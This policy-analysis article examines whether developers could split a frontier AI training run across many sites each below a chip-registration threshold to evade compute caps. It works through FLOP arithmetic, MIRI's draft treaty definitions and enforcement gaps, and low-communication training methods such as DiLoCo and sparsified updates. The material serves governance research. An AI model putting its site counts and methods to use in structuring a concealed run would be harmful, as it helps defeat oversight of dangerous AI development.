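# Splitting a frontier AI training run across many sub-threshold chip stockpiles: feasibility, cost and effect on compute caps

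## Compute caps and how large models are trained

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train an AI model, or a threshold that triggers a legal duty. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations run during training. For large models, developers run these operations over text and other data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute only roughly predicts a model's abilities, but a regulator can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do, and reaching a high total requires expensive hardware that few firms make.

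Rules of this sort come in two forms. A run cap requires a developer to report, submit to inspection or stop when a training run exceeds a stated number of operations. A registration threshold requires anyone who holds a group of AI chips above a stated size to declare it and let an authority monitor it. A regulator who expects some developers to cheat on a run cap also needs something like a registration threshold, because operations on undeclared chips are very hard to count.

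The obvious gap in a compute cap is that small groups of chips don't have to be registered. A developer could in principle spread chips over many sites below the registration threshold and use them all at once for one training run, called a split run. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) treat this as a form of "compute structuring", which means dividing a run into smaller workloads to avoid oversight. They judge that recent training methods make it significantly more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. How practical a split run is depends largely on how large it has to be and how much data the chips have to send one another during training.

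### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or "floating-point operation", is a single arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part, though some laws also include whole-number operations. A FLOP total is easy to confuse with a speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a processor that policy papers use as a yardstick, has a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. One H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity, whatever chip provides it.

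For the language models in question, a short formula gives the training compute to a good approximation:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. These count as two operations under the convention that the US Commerce Department adopted in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), so the forward pass takes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, takes twice as many, 4N, because each layer has to calculate one set of corrections for its own parameters and another to pass back to the layer before it. The total is 6N operations per token,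 or 6ND for D tokens.

In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6×10^22 FLOP. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from the research group Epoch AI, gives the same figure. No chip runs at its top speed throughout training. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves, and at 30 per cent a single H100 would need a little over six years to train INTELLECT-1.

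Under the usual scaling practice, known as Chinchilla scaling, developers increase the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size. A model eight times larger takes 64 times the compute.

In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, the N in 6ND should count only the parameters that the token uses. The formula describes pre-training, the first and usually longest phase, in which every forward pass is followed by a backward pass. Much of the later phase, post-training, now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of forward to backward passes in this phase as high as 1,000 to 1. A token that the model generates but does not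 train on takes about 2N operations, so 6ND would overstate the compute used for those tokens.

A regulator can also estimate total compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. The European Commission (2025) lists both a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. Neither calculation includes the chips' location. A thousand chips spread across sixty towns do as many operations as a thousand in one hall if they run at the same utilisation, but matching that utilisation is the difficult part of a split run.

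### What the chips send one another

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model to predict each next token (the forward pass) and compares the predictions with the real text to measure the error. The backward pass then computes the gradient, a set of numbers, one per parameter, that measure how strongly and in which direction a small change in that parameter would alter the error. An algorithm called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly, and the next step starts from the updated model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps to train, based on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million.

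Each step needs the result of the one before, so developers can't run the 235,000 steps in parallel on different chips. They have to divide the work within each step. The three main ways to do this differ in what data the chips send each other.

**Data parallelism** copies the whole model. Each copy, or replica, processes its own share of the batch and computes its own gradient. The replicas then average their gradients and apply the same update, so they stay identical. This requires sending a gradient as large as the model once per step. In a simple example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and the averaging takes another second, so communication takes up 20 per cent of the training time.

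**Tensor parallelism** splits individual layers across several chips. A layer is mostly a large table of parameters by which the computer multiplies its input, and each chip holds a slice of that table. No chip then has the layer's full output, so the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In every layer, the chips exchange activations (the intermediate values that tokens take on inside the model) on the way forward and the matching gradients on the way back. A model of 80 layers needs hundreds of these exchanges per step, and the next calculation has to wait for each one.

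**Pipeline parallelism** splits the model between layers. The first group of chips might hold layers 1 to 20, the second layers 21 to 40, and so on. Activations pass forward from group to group, and gradients with respect to those activations pass back. Data moves between groups only at these boundaries, so they communicate far less often than under tensor parallelism. Some chips sit idle, since the last group can't start until the first tokens reach it, but developers reduce the idle time by feeding the batch through in small portions.

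A connection's bandwidth and latency determine which of these it can carry. Bandwidth is the amount of data it moves per second, and latency is the delay before data sent from one end starts to arrive at the other. The gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model, at 32 bits per parameter, is 320 gigabits, and plain data parallelism requires transferring it at every step. This takes about 3 seconds over a datacentre link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), but nearly an hour and a half over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI takes as typical.

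More bandwidth does not reduce latency. Light in glass fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal between two places 5,000 kilometres apart takes about 25 milliseconds each way. This delay hardly matters for data parallelism, which needs only one large exchange per step, but it makes tensor parallelism impractically slow. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, 300 exchanges would add 15 seconds to a step that might otherwise take four.

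Large runs combine all three forms of parallelism. A common arrangement uses tensor parallelism among the chips with the fastest links, often inside a single server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism between the resulting groups, each of which holds one replica of the model. A split run would most naturally use the same arrangement, with replicas at different sites exchanging gradients or a compressed summary of their changes. If a site is too small to hold a replica, the pipeline would also have to run between sites.

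### One coordinator or many contributors

Leading AI companies already train models across several sites, to get enough electricity rather than to conceal the training. Kryś and colleagues cite GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, which OpenAI and Google trained in more than one datacentre, though the companies have not published the distances between sites. The largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts. Kryś and colleagues also cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few single locations can supply.

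They call this distributed training, in which one organisation controls a whole run spread across many places. They use "decentralised training" for runs that are also spread across many places, but where a community of contributors supplies the chips and no central body coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, though they add that no training protocol is fully decentralised yet. These terms are not settled, and Epoch AI also uses "decentralized training" for the large companies' linked datacentres, adding "over the internet" when it means the other kind.

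This distinction affects how far the evidence from decentralised projects applies. A developer who split a run to stay under a registration threshold would be a single coordinator, so the run would count as distributed. However, its sites would be small and probably connected by ordinary internet links, as in decentralised projects. Those projects' results are therefore good evidence of whether the training methods work, but weaker evidence of how many chips a determined organisation could gather. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that decentralised developers will amass a frontier amount of compute this decade, but it bases this on the size of past volunteer and cryptocurrency networks, and a state or rich company does not depend on volunteers.

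### The figures in law and in proposals

The run caps now in force trigger duties but do not forbid large runs. The European Union has the lowest. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Providers may contest the classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and must document their compute estimate and how they made it. The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, together with a test of what the model can generate, to help decide whether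 a model counts as general-purpose. It can amend the systemic-risk threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, as Harned notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer therefore cannot get under the threshold by labelling part of the work as something other than training. The law's compliance requirements fall mainly on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

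The United States briefly had a federal rule with both kinds of threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report their existence, location and total power. The order defined such a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", with networking of over 100 Gbit/s between them and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). Some accounts instead give 300 Gbit/s, which comes from the Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024, a change noted by Mayer Brown (2024). The proposed rule also dropped the words about a single datacentre, so several buildings with fast enough links could have counted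 as one cluster. The order is no longer in force (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, AGORA database of AI laws).

The order's cluster threshold was a way to find the few facilities that could cross its model threshold quickly. A capacity of 10^20 operations per second is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and a cluster of that size, running at its theoretical top speed, would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The cluster threshold would not catch a developer that trained for longer in smaller facilities, but a reporting rule for well-known companies hardly needed to.

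A ban has to be much tighter. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval from inspectors of both countries, who would see the code and the data. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. For post-training, the ban would begin at 10^23 FLOP, and any further training of a model that predates the treaty would count as post-training. To prevent developers from using numerical precision to shrink the count, parties would count the total operations in the format used or their 16-bit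 equivalent, whichever is higher.

The draft supports this run cap with a registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, over 6,000 times lower than the one in the executive order. Larger groups of chips could exist only in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues explain that limiting the operations per second of unmonitored hardware should make a forbidden run on it infeasibly slow. This argument is plainly right for one site, but it holds for many sites working together only if splitting a run among them is hard. The notes to the draft acknowledge this by giving the difficulty of training across several sub-threshold groups as one reason for a low limit.

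They chose a low run cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because the same compute produces more capable models every year. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years at that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match what 9×10^24 FLOP achieves today. A cap fixed in FLOP therefore permits more capable models over time even if nobody splits a run, which is part of their case for also restricting research on algorithms.

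### Where the frontier lies

"Frontier" training runs are the largest of their day, so the term has no fixed value in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. That was roughly 1,000 times the compute used for the largest models trained over the internet at the time. Developers of closed models seldom publish such numbers, and Scher and colleagues note that public data allow confident estimates for only some models.

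The 2026 figure has to be a projection. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold each year. If that pace held after Grok 4, the largest runs of October 2026 would use nearly 4×10^27 FLOP. Estimates based on hardware are similar. Epoch AI estimates that the largest datacentres of late 2025, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, can deliver about 3×10^20 useful FLOP per second in 8-bit training. A hundred days at that rate would yield 2.6×10^27 FLOP, though this measures the site's capacity rather than any known run. A few times 10^27 FLOP is a reasonable working figure for the present frontier, but the figure of 5×10^26 for a named model is firmer.

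The table compares the legal figures with Grok 4's training compute. Its last column gives the number of H100s needed to reach each total in 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 30 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What the figure marks | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring begin | about 4 |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on post-training; EU: part of the test for a general-purpose model | about 40 |
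| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on all training | about 400 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | about 4,000 |
| 10^26 | California SB 53; US Executive Order 14110 (repealed) | about 40,000 |
| 5×10^26 | Grok 4, on Epoch AI's estimate | about 200,000 |

Breaking a cap can therefore take far less compute than training a frontier model. A run just over the limit in MIRI's draft treaty would use one five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute, and developers have already exceeded that limit with models well behind the leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. A developer hiding a run from the California law would need a hundred times as many chips as one violating the treaty, and would avoid only paperwork. The treaty would be harder to enforce, because the forbidden run is small and developers would have a strong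 reason to hide it.

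## What a sub-threshold site is and how much it can compute

Any rule that makes owners register groups of chips has to define where one group ends and the next begins. MIRI's draft treaty, the most restrictive proposal in the literature according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), does this with the term "covered chip cluster". Countries that join would have to keep every covered cluster in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body, where inspectors could monitor it. A site in a split run is a group of chips that, considered alone, is just too small to count as a covered cluster.

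### The definition

A group of chips is a covered cluster if the chips have some connection with one another and together exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues rate one H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, so the limit is 15,824 TFLOP/s. Their earlier text rounded the H100 up to 990, giving 15,840. Since a revision in April 2026, a group of connected chips is also covered if it has more high-bandwidth memory than 16 H100s.

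The chips count as connected if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The 2023 executive order instead required both a single datacentre and fast links, so it didn't cover chips spread across many towns, however closely they worked together.

The size limit is based on the chips' theoretical top speed, adjusted for numerical precision. Scher and colleagues multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so its score is the same in both. A site can therefore double its operations per second by training in 8-bit without getting closer to the registration threshold. The run cap does not adjust for precision, so 8-bit operations count towards it in full.

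The number of chips allowed at a site depends on the chip model. By Rahman's figures, 50 of Nvidia's older A100s equal slightly under 16 H100-equivalents. The GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, is about 164, so a site could have only seven of those chips if only speed counted.

### Hard cases

More than 16 H100s in the same place form a covered cluster, whether or not they are connected. A firm that puts 16 H100s in each of two rooms in one building therefore has a covered cluster of 32 chips, even though neither room exceeds the limit. Scher and colleagues give a smaller example of three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers, with exactly 16 chips, would fall outside the definition. The definition has no ownership test, so two tenants of a commercial datacentre with ten H100s each would also form a covered cluster. It also doesn't specify a distance,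 so it is unclear whether neighbouring buildings count as one place or two.

If the two groups of 16 are in different cities and train one model together over ordinary internet connections, they are still a covered cluster, because they are networked to perform a workload together. That condition applies at any connection speed. They don't meet the location condition, or the bandwidth condition if they are connected at 100 Mbit/s, which is only 1/250 of the 25 Gbit/s in the definition. With enough sites, the bandwidth condition might apply too. The draft's figure is for the total bandwidth between all the separate machines, so read literally, 300 sites with 100 Mbit/s each would exceed it. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they compare the figure with single internet connections in their notes.

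Chips in storage count as well. Twenty H100s boxed in a warehouse count because they are in the same place, and the definition does not require them to have power or a network. A box of 16 or fewer would still need no registration. Article V of the draft also counts broken, surplus or decommissioned chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, so an owner cannot remove chips from the register by declaring them scrap.

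Under the definition alone, an owner could move chips between several places without ever having a covered cluster, as long as no place held more than 16 at a time. Other parts of Article V fill this gap. Owners may keep groups below the threshold outside declared facilities only if they do not rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, and countries may not break up a covered cluster to bring its parts under the limit. Countries must also give the technical body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for its approval. Read literally, this rule applies to the sale of a single chip.

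In a relay run, the chips stay put and the model's weights move from one site to the next. It is debatable whether sites that work in turn perform a workload "together". But Article V also forbids the use of unregistered chips for prohibited training, so a relay run that exceeded the run cap would break the treaty either way.

### A ban that is hard to enforce

A split run is therefore already illegal under the draft, and was before the April 2026 revision. The original definition's wording about performing workloads together already ruled out distributed training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes that definition as having "a sort of loophole", but makes clear that the problem is enforcement, since the wording could not help an inspector find a split run.

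Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. A group of 16 chips belongs on the register only if it works with others, so the authorities would notice it was missing only if they already knew about that connection, which a developer could conceal. An inspector who came across one site would find a lawful number of chips and, as Rahman points out, might be unable to prove that they were part of a larger run.

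The ban on joint work still makes prosecution easier, because the authorities only have to show that the sites worked together and had more than 16 H100-equivalents between them. They don't have to show that a run exceeded the cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would mean reconstructing how long and how efficiently every site had trained. Two sites with nine H100s each would break the ban on the first day of joint training, years before they could reach the cap.

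Such broad wording also covers harmless work, because it applies to every kind of workload, not only training. If a company had ten H100s in each of two offices and used them together to run an existing chatbot, they would be a covered cluster. The company would have to move the chips to a declared facility or separate the work.

Some of the draft's other provisions cover small groups of chips before anyone links them. A country may not spread its AI chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the technical body can order it to consolidate them further. Countries must also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and accumulation of chips. The version of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why the drafters did not require registration of every chip. They expect few "loose" chips to remain unaccounted for once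 countries have catalogued all the larger groups, and they count on whistleblowers to report new ones. The first expectation matters most for a split run, which needs many loose chips.

### Why 16 chips and 25 Gbit/s

The drafters wanted limits that ordinary people would not exceed by accident but that would still prevent dangerous training. They set the bandwidth limit at 25 Gbit/s, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacentre but much slower than the links of 400 Gbit/s or more that Rahman describes as standard inside modern datacentres. MIRI explains that developers considered consumer connections impractically slow for training, so a group of chips without a fast link seemed to pose little danger. Low-communication training, in which replicas train separately for many steps between exchanges, weakens that assumption.

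The limit is set at 16 H100s partly because very few individuals own that many. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft's definition of AI chips also includes hardware designed for other purposes if it "can be effectively repurposed". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit corresponds to between 48 and 160 such machines. No household would reach it, but a university laboratory or animation studio with 50 powerful graphics computers in one building might.

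Enforcement was a reason to set the limit higher, because small groups of chips are harder to find. In their notes, Scher and colleagues judge that a datacentre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They knew a limit of 16 would be challenging to enforce, but chose it partly because a lower one would be even harder. Even so, they say the limit might have to fall to 8, and they would give the technical body the power to change it.

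They also argue that whatever people can train on 16 H100s in a realistic time probably poses little risk, provided that the treaty also bans research into better algorithms. That ban is important because a small site could contribute to a dangerous model by testing ideas, even if it could never train the model itself. Barnett (2025), one of the draft's authors, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much hardware their inventors had needed. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even with hardware limited to 8 H100s.

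The last reason is speed. The drafters wanted it to be possible for a single site to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, but impractical for it to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic".

### The output of one site

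Sixteen H100s have a combined top speed of 31.68×10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Rahman's results imply a utilisation of about 40 per cent, a little more cautious than the drafters' figure. The useful output of one site is then

31.68×10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.27×10^16 FLOP per second

Rahman takes 740 days as the longest practical run under a treaty that slows AI progress. That is about 64 million seconds, so one site could complete 8.1×10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth below the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The site would need two and a half years to reach that threshold.

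The site would pass 10^24 FLOP within 740 days if its utilisation exceeded 49 per cent. At the drafters' figure of 50 per cent, it would do so with about ten days to spare. In 16-bit arithmetic, its output would halve and the run would take five years. Few developers would want to attempt such a long run.

This protection does not extend to post-training. One site could exceed the draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP in about three months if the model fitted in its memory, so its owner would not have to split the work or train for unusually long. For models released before the treaty, enforcing the ban on large-scale post-training would depend on inspectors finding individual small sites.

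The next table gives the time one site would need to reach each total and the fewest sites that could reach it in 740 days. It assumes that splitting the work causes no losses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What the figure marks | Time at one site | Sites for 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 9 days | 1 |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on post-training | 3 months | 1 |
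| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on all training | 2.5 years | 2 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 25 years | 13 |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | 250 years | 124 |
| 5×10^26 | Grok 4, on Epoch AI's estimate | 1,250 years | 618 |
| 4×10^27 | Projected frontier, October 2026 | 10,000 years | about 4,900 |

A second site is enough to break the treaty's ban within the time limit. But a run the size of Grok 4's would take one site about 1,250 years, and finishing it in two years would take more than 600 sites. Those sites would have just under 10,000 H100s in total, far fewer than the 200,000 needed for a 100-day run in 16-bit arithmetic, mainly because the two-year run would last more than seven times as long.

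These site counts are minimums, calculated as if 618 scattered sites trained a model as effectively as the same chips in one datacentre and no site ever waited for data or broke down. A real split run would need more sites. How many more would depend on how much progress the developer lost through slow connections and infrequent exchanges between sites.

### Is 16 chips too strict?

In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter argued that the limit was too low. The commenter assumed that the largest current runs used 5×10^26 FLOP, with 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100 and 50 per cent utilisation, and calculated that a 16-chip site would need 1,981 years to match them, far longer than anyone expected the ban to last. Since runs of this size had not yet caused a catastrophe, the commenter thought it would be safe to allow sites that needed about 50 years to catch up. After allowing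 for algorithms to become ten times more efficient, the commenter arrived at a limit of about 64 H100s.

In its reply, MIRI pointed out that developers now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed and cuts the 1,981 years to about 990. (The figure of 1,250 years is higher because it assumes 40 per cent utilisation.) MIRI thought most of the disagreement came from using different baselines. The commenter measured the site against the current frontier, while the draft measures it against a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower.

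The reply defended the lower cap by referring to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. There MIRI agrees that current frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but argues that they may be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own. MIRI also argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of how much more compute would be safe, and that the treaty would take perhaps one or two years to come into force, while algorithms kept improving.

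The commenter's allowance for better algorithms looks small. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate the drafters cite, a tenfold improvement takes just over two years, not fifty. The treaty's research ban would slow this progress, but it would have to work almost perfectly for the 64-chip limit to stay safe for decades.

A site with 64 chips would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in under eight months, so a 64-chip limit is too loose for anyone who accepts that cap. Someone who thinks today's frontier models are safe has good reason to call a 16-chip limit too strict for a site working alone. But the commenter's calculation leaves out the possibility that sites might work together. Matching Grok 4 in 740 days would take 618 sites with 16 chips each, 155 sites with 64 chips or 1,235 sites with 8 chips. Each 64-chip site could also hold a larger model than a 16-chip site.

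A lower limit therefore makes a split run more work, but it also requires the authorities to find smaller groups of chips. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor even groups of 16. However, a single site would have to train for 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI expects that a run of this unprecedented length might be discovered. Two sites working together with little loss of efficiency would need only about half that time.

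## The communication bottleneck and the methods that reduce it

Two sites can halve the length of a run only if they spend little time waiting for each other's data. With plain data parallelism, sites on ordinary internet connections would spend almost all their time waiting. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to cut the traffic between sites by a factor of several hundred or more, although most of their controlled tests used models far smaller than frontier models.

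### Why simple splitting fails

Epoch AI illustrates the problem with DeepSeek-V3 and its 671 billion parameters. Suppose that its replicas were in different places, each with an upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. After every step, each replica would have to send its gradient and receive the average, at 32 bits per parameter each way:

2 × 671×10^9 × 32 ÷ (60×10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds

That is about 8 days for one update, or more than 5,000 years for all 235,000. These figures include only communication time and assume that every site has enough memory for the whole model.

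Doubling the connection speed only halves the wait. To fit 235,000 updates into 740 days, Rahman's limit for a practical run, each site would need about 160 Gbit/s even if the computing took no time. That is more than six times the 25 Gbit/s at which MIRI's draft treaty counts separate machines as connected. Using a much smaller model doesn't solve the problem either. Epoch AI calculates that the largest model that sites could synchronise within ten minutes at 60 Mbit/s has about 600 million parameters. At ten minutes per update, 235,000 updates would still take four and a half years.

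Latency is a much smaller obstacle. The time for an exchange is roughly the delay plus the size of the message divided by the bandwidth, so a delay of 100 milliseconds adds 0.03 per cent to a message that takes five minutes to send. Some exchanges need many messages in a row. If 34 sites pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, each exchange takes 66 successive transfers, but the delays still total less than seven seconds. Rahman models a latency of 100 milliseconds and also finds no significant effect.

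### Training alone between exchanges

The simplest way to reduce the traffic is to exchange data less often. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm), each replica trains on its own data for H steps, called inner steps. The replicas then average their parameters and start again from the average. With H = 100, they communicate a hundredth as often. Stich formally introduced the method in 2018 and proved that it converges, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025).

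The drawback is that the replicas drift apart as each adapts to the text it has seen. Averaging them can then produce a worse model than training on all the text together, and this risk grows the longer the replicas train separately. Most earlier work therefore exchanged data at least every 20 steps, which is too often for a slow connection.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made much longer intervals workable. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, uses one optimiser within each replica and a second one to combine the replicas' work:

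1. All replicas start with the same parameters.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. The inner optimiser is AdamW, a standard choice for language models.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The result is its total change over the H steps.
4. The replicas average their changes.
5. The outer optimiser uses the average to update the shared parameters, and every replica starts the next round from the result.

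The averaged change plays the part of a gradient, so researchers call it a pseudo-gradient or outer gradient. Suppose that a parameter starts at 1.00 and that two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their changes are 0.10 and 0.06, with an average of 0.08. Local SGD would simply set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo also adds momentum, a running total of the averaged changes from earlier rounds:

m ← βm + Δ

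θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here Δ is the averaged change, m is the momentum, β sets how quickly old changes fade, θ stands for the shared parameters and α sets the size of the update. If the replicas keep moving a parameter in the same direction, the momentum grows and the parameter moves faster. If they move it back and forth, the changes largely cancel out. This second optimiser makes a clear difference. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues on a model with 512 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it. (Loss is the average error in predicting text held back from training, so lower is better.)

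The main test of DiLoCo in 2023 used a model with 150 million parameters, 8 replicas and H = 500. Results were measured in perplexity; a perplexity of 15 can be read as uncertainty among 15 equally likely next tokens. DiLoCo reached 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a conventional run with the same data and computation, while communicating 500 times less often. A conventional run with eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

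DiLoCo's small lead over conventional training has not generalised well. Douillard and colleagues had tuned the outer optimiser and left the inner settings unchanged, which may have favoured their method. When Sarfi and colleagues compared the two on their 512-million-parameter model, with 8 replicas and H = 15, conventional training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. With only two replicas there may be no gap. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, trained a one-billion-parameter model at H = 30 and got a loss of 2.49 with both methods. It is safer to assume that DiLoCo modestly reduces model quality, and that the reduction grows with the number of replicas and the length of the interval.

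DiLoCo reduces how often the replicas communicate, but each message is still as large as the model. In Epoch AI's example, exchanging data every 500 steps would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. At 8 days each, those 470 exchanges would still take nearly 11 years.

### Making each message smaller

Replicas can also send less data in each exchange, for example through quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with billions for a 32-bit number. Rounding this coarse would ruin most calculations, so the replicas apply it only to the messages they send. They train at higher precision and convert the messages back before averaging them.

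Shortening each number in the messages to 4 or even 2 bits seems to reduce performance surprisingly little. In 2025, Douillard and colleagues found no sign of worse performance with 4-bit messages, even for models with billions of parameters. Sarfi and colleagues used 2 bits, which allow only four possible values. Their method divides the range of each group of numbers into four bins and sends each bin's average with the message, so that the receiver can replace each 2-bit code with the average for its bin. The loss was 2.70 with both 32 bits and 2 bits, but jumped to 4.79 with 1 bit. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, 4-bit messages would cut the 11 years of communication to about 16 months.

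Sparsification goes further by leaving most of the numbers out. In top-k, its most effective form, a replica sends only the k largest changes and treats the rest as zero. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3 per cent of the values, they got a lower loss by picking the largest (2.70) than by picking at random (2.98).

Each number sent also needs an address to identify its parameter, and with strong quantisation these addresses take up most of the message. Sarfi and colleagues keep them short by dividing the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and choosing the largest changes within each block, so that each address takes only 12 bits. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues applied this method to a model with 72 billion parameters. They sent 64 values from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its address. This averages 14 bits for every 64 parameters, compared with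 2,048 bits in a full 32-bit message, a reduction by a factor of 146.

### Carrying unsent changes forward

If a replica threw away the small changes, a parameter that needed many small adjustments in the same direction might never move. Error feedback prevents this by having each replica keep a record of the changes it has not yet sent. After each round, the replica adds its new changes to the record, sends the largest entries and removes them from the record.

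Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 each round and a replica sends only totals above 1. Without error feedback, the other replicas would never receive the change, because error feedback is what lets the unsent amounts add up until they pass 1. Sarfi and colleagues also reduce the stored total by 5 per cent each round, so it goes from 0.30 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11. The replica therefore sends the information in the fourth round, late and slightly reduced.

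Top-k was difficult to combine with DiLoCo. In 2025, Douillard and colleagues found that dropping small values worked significantly worse than using fewer bits. Sarfi and colleagues saw the same problem when they added top-k to ordinary DiLoCo, and error feedback alone did not fix it. They suspect that the outer momentum is responsible, because it keeps repeating the few large changes that get through until these dominate the updates.

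Their method, SparseLoCo, therefore replaces the shared outer momentum with the record of unsent changes, which also accumulates changes that point in the same direction over many rounds. To check that this was plausible, they gave each DiLoCo replica its own momentum and repeatedly deleted the largest entries, just as a replica removes the largest entries from its record when it sends them. The loss was nearly the same, at 2.761 compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo.

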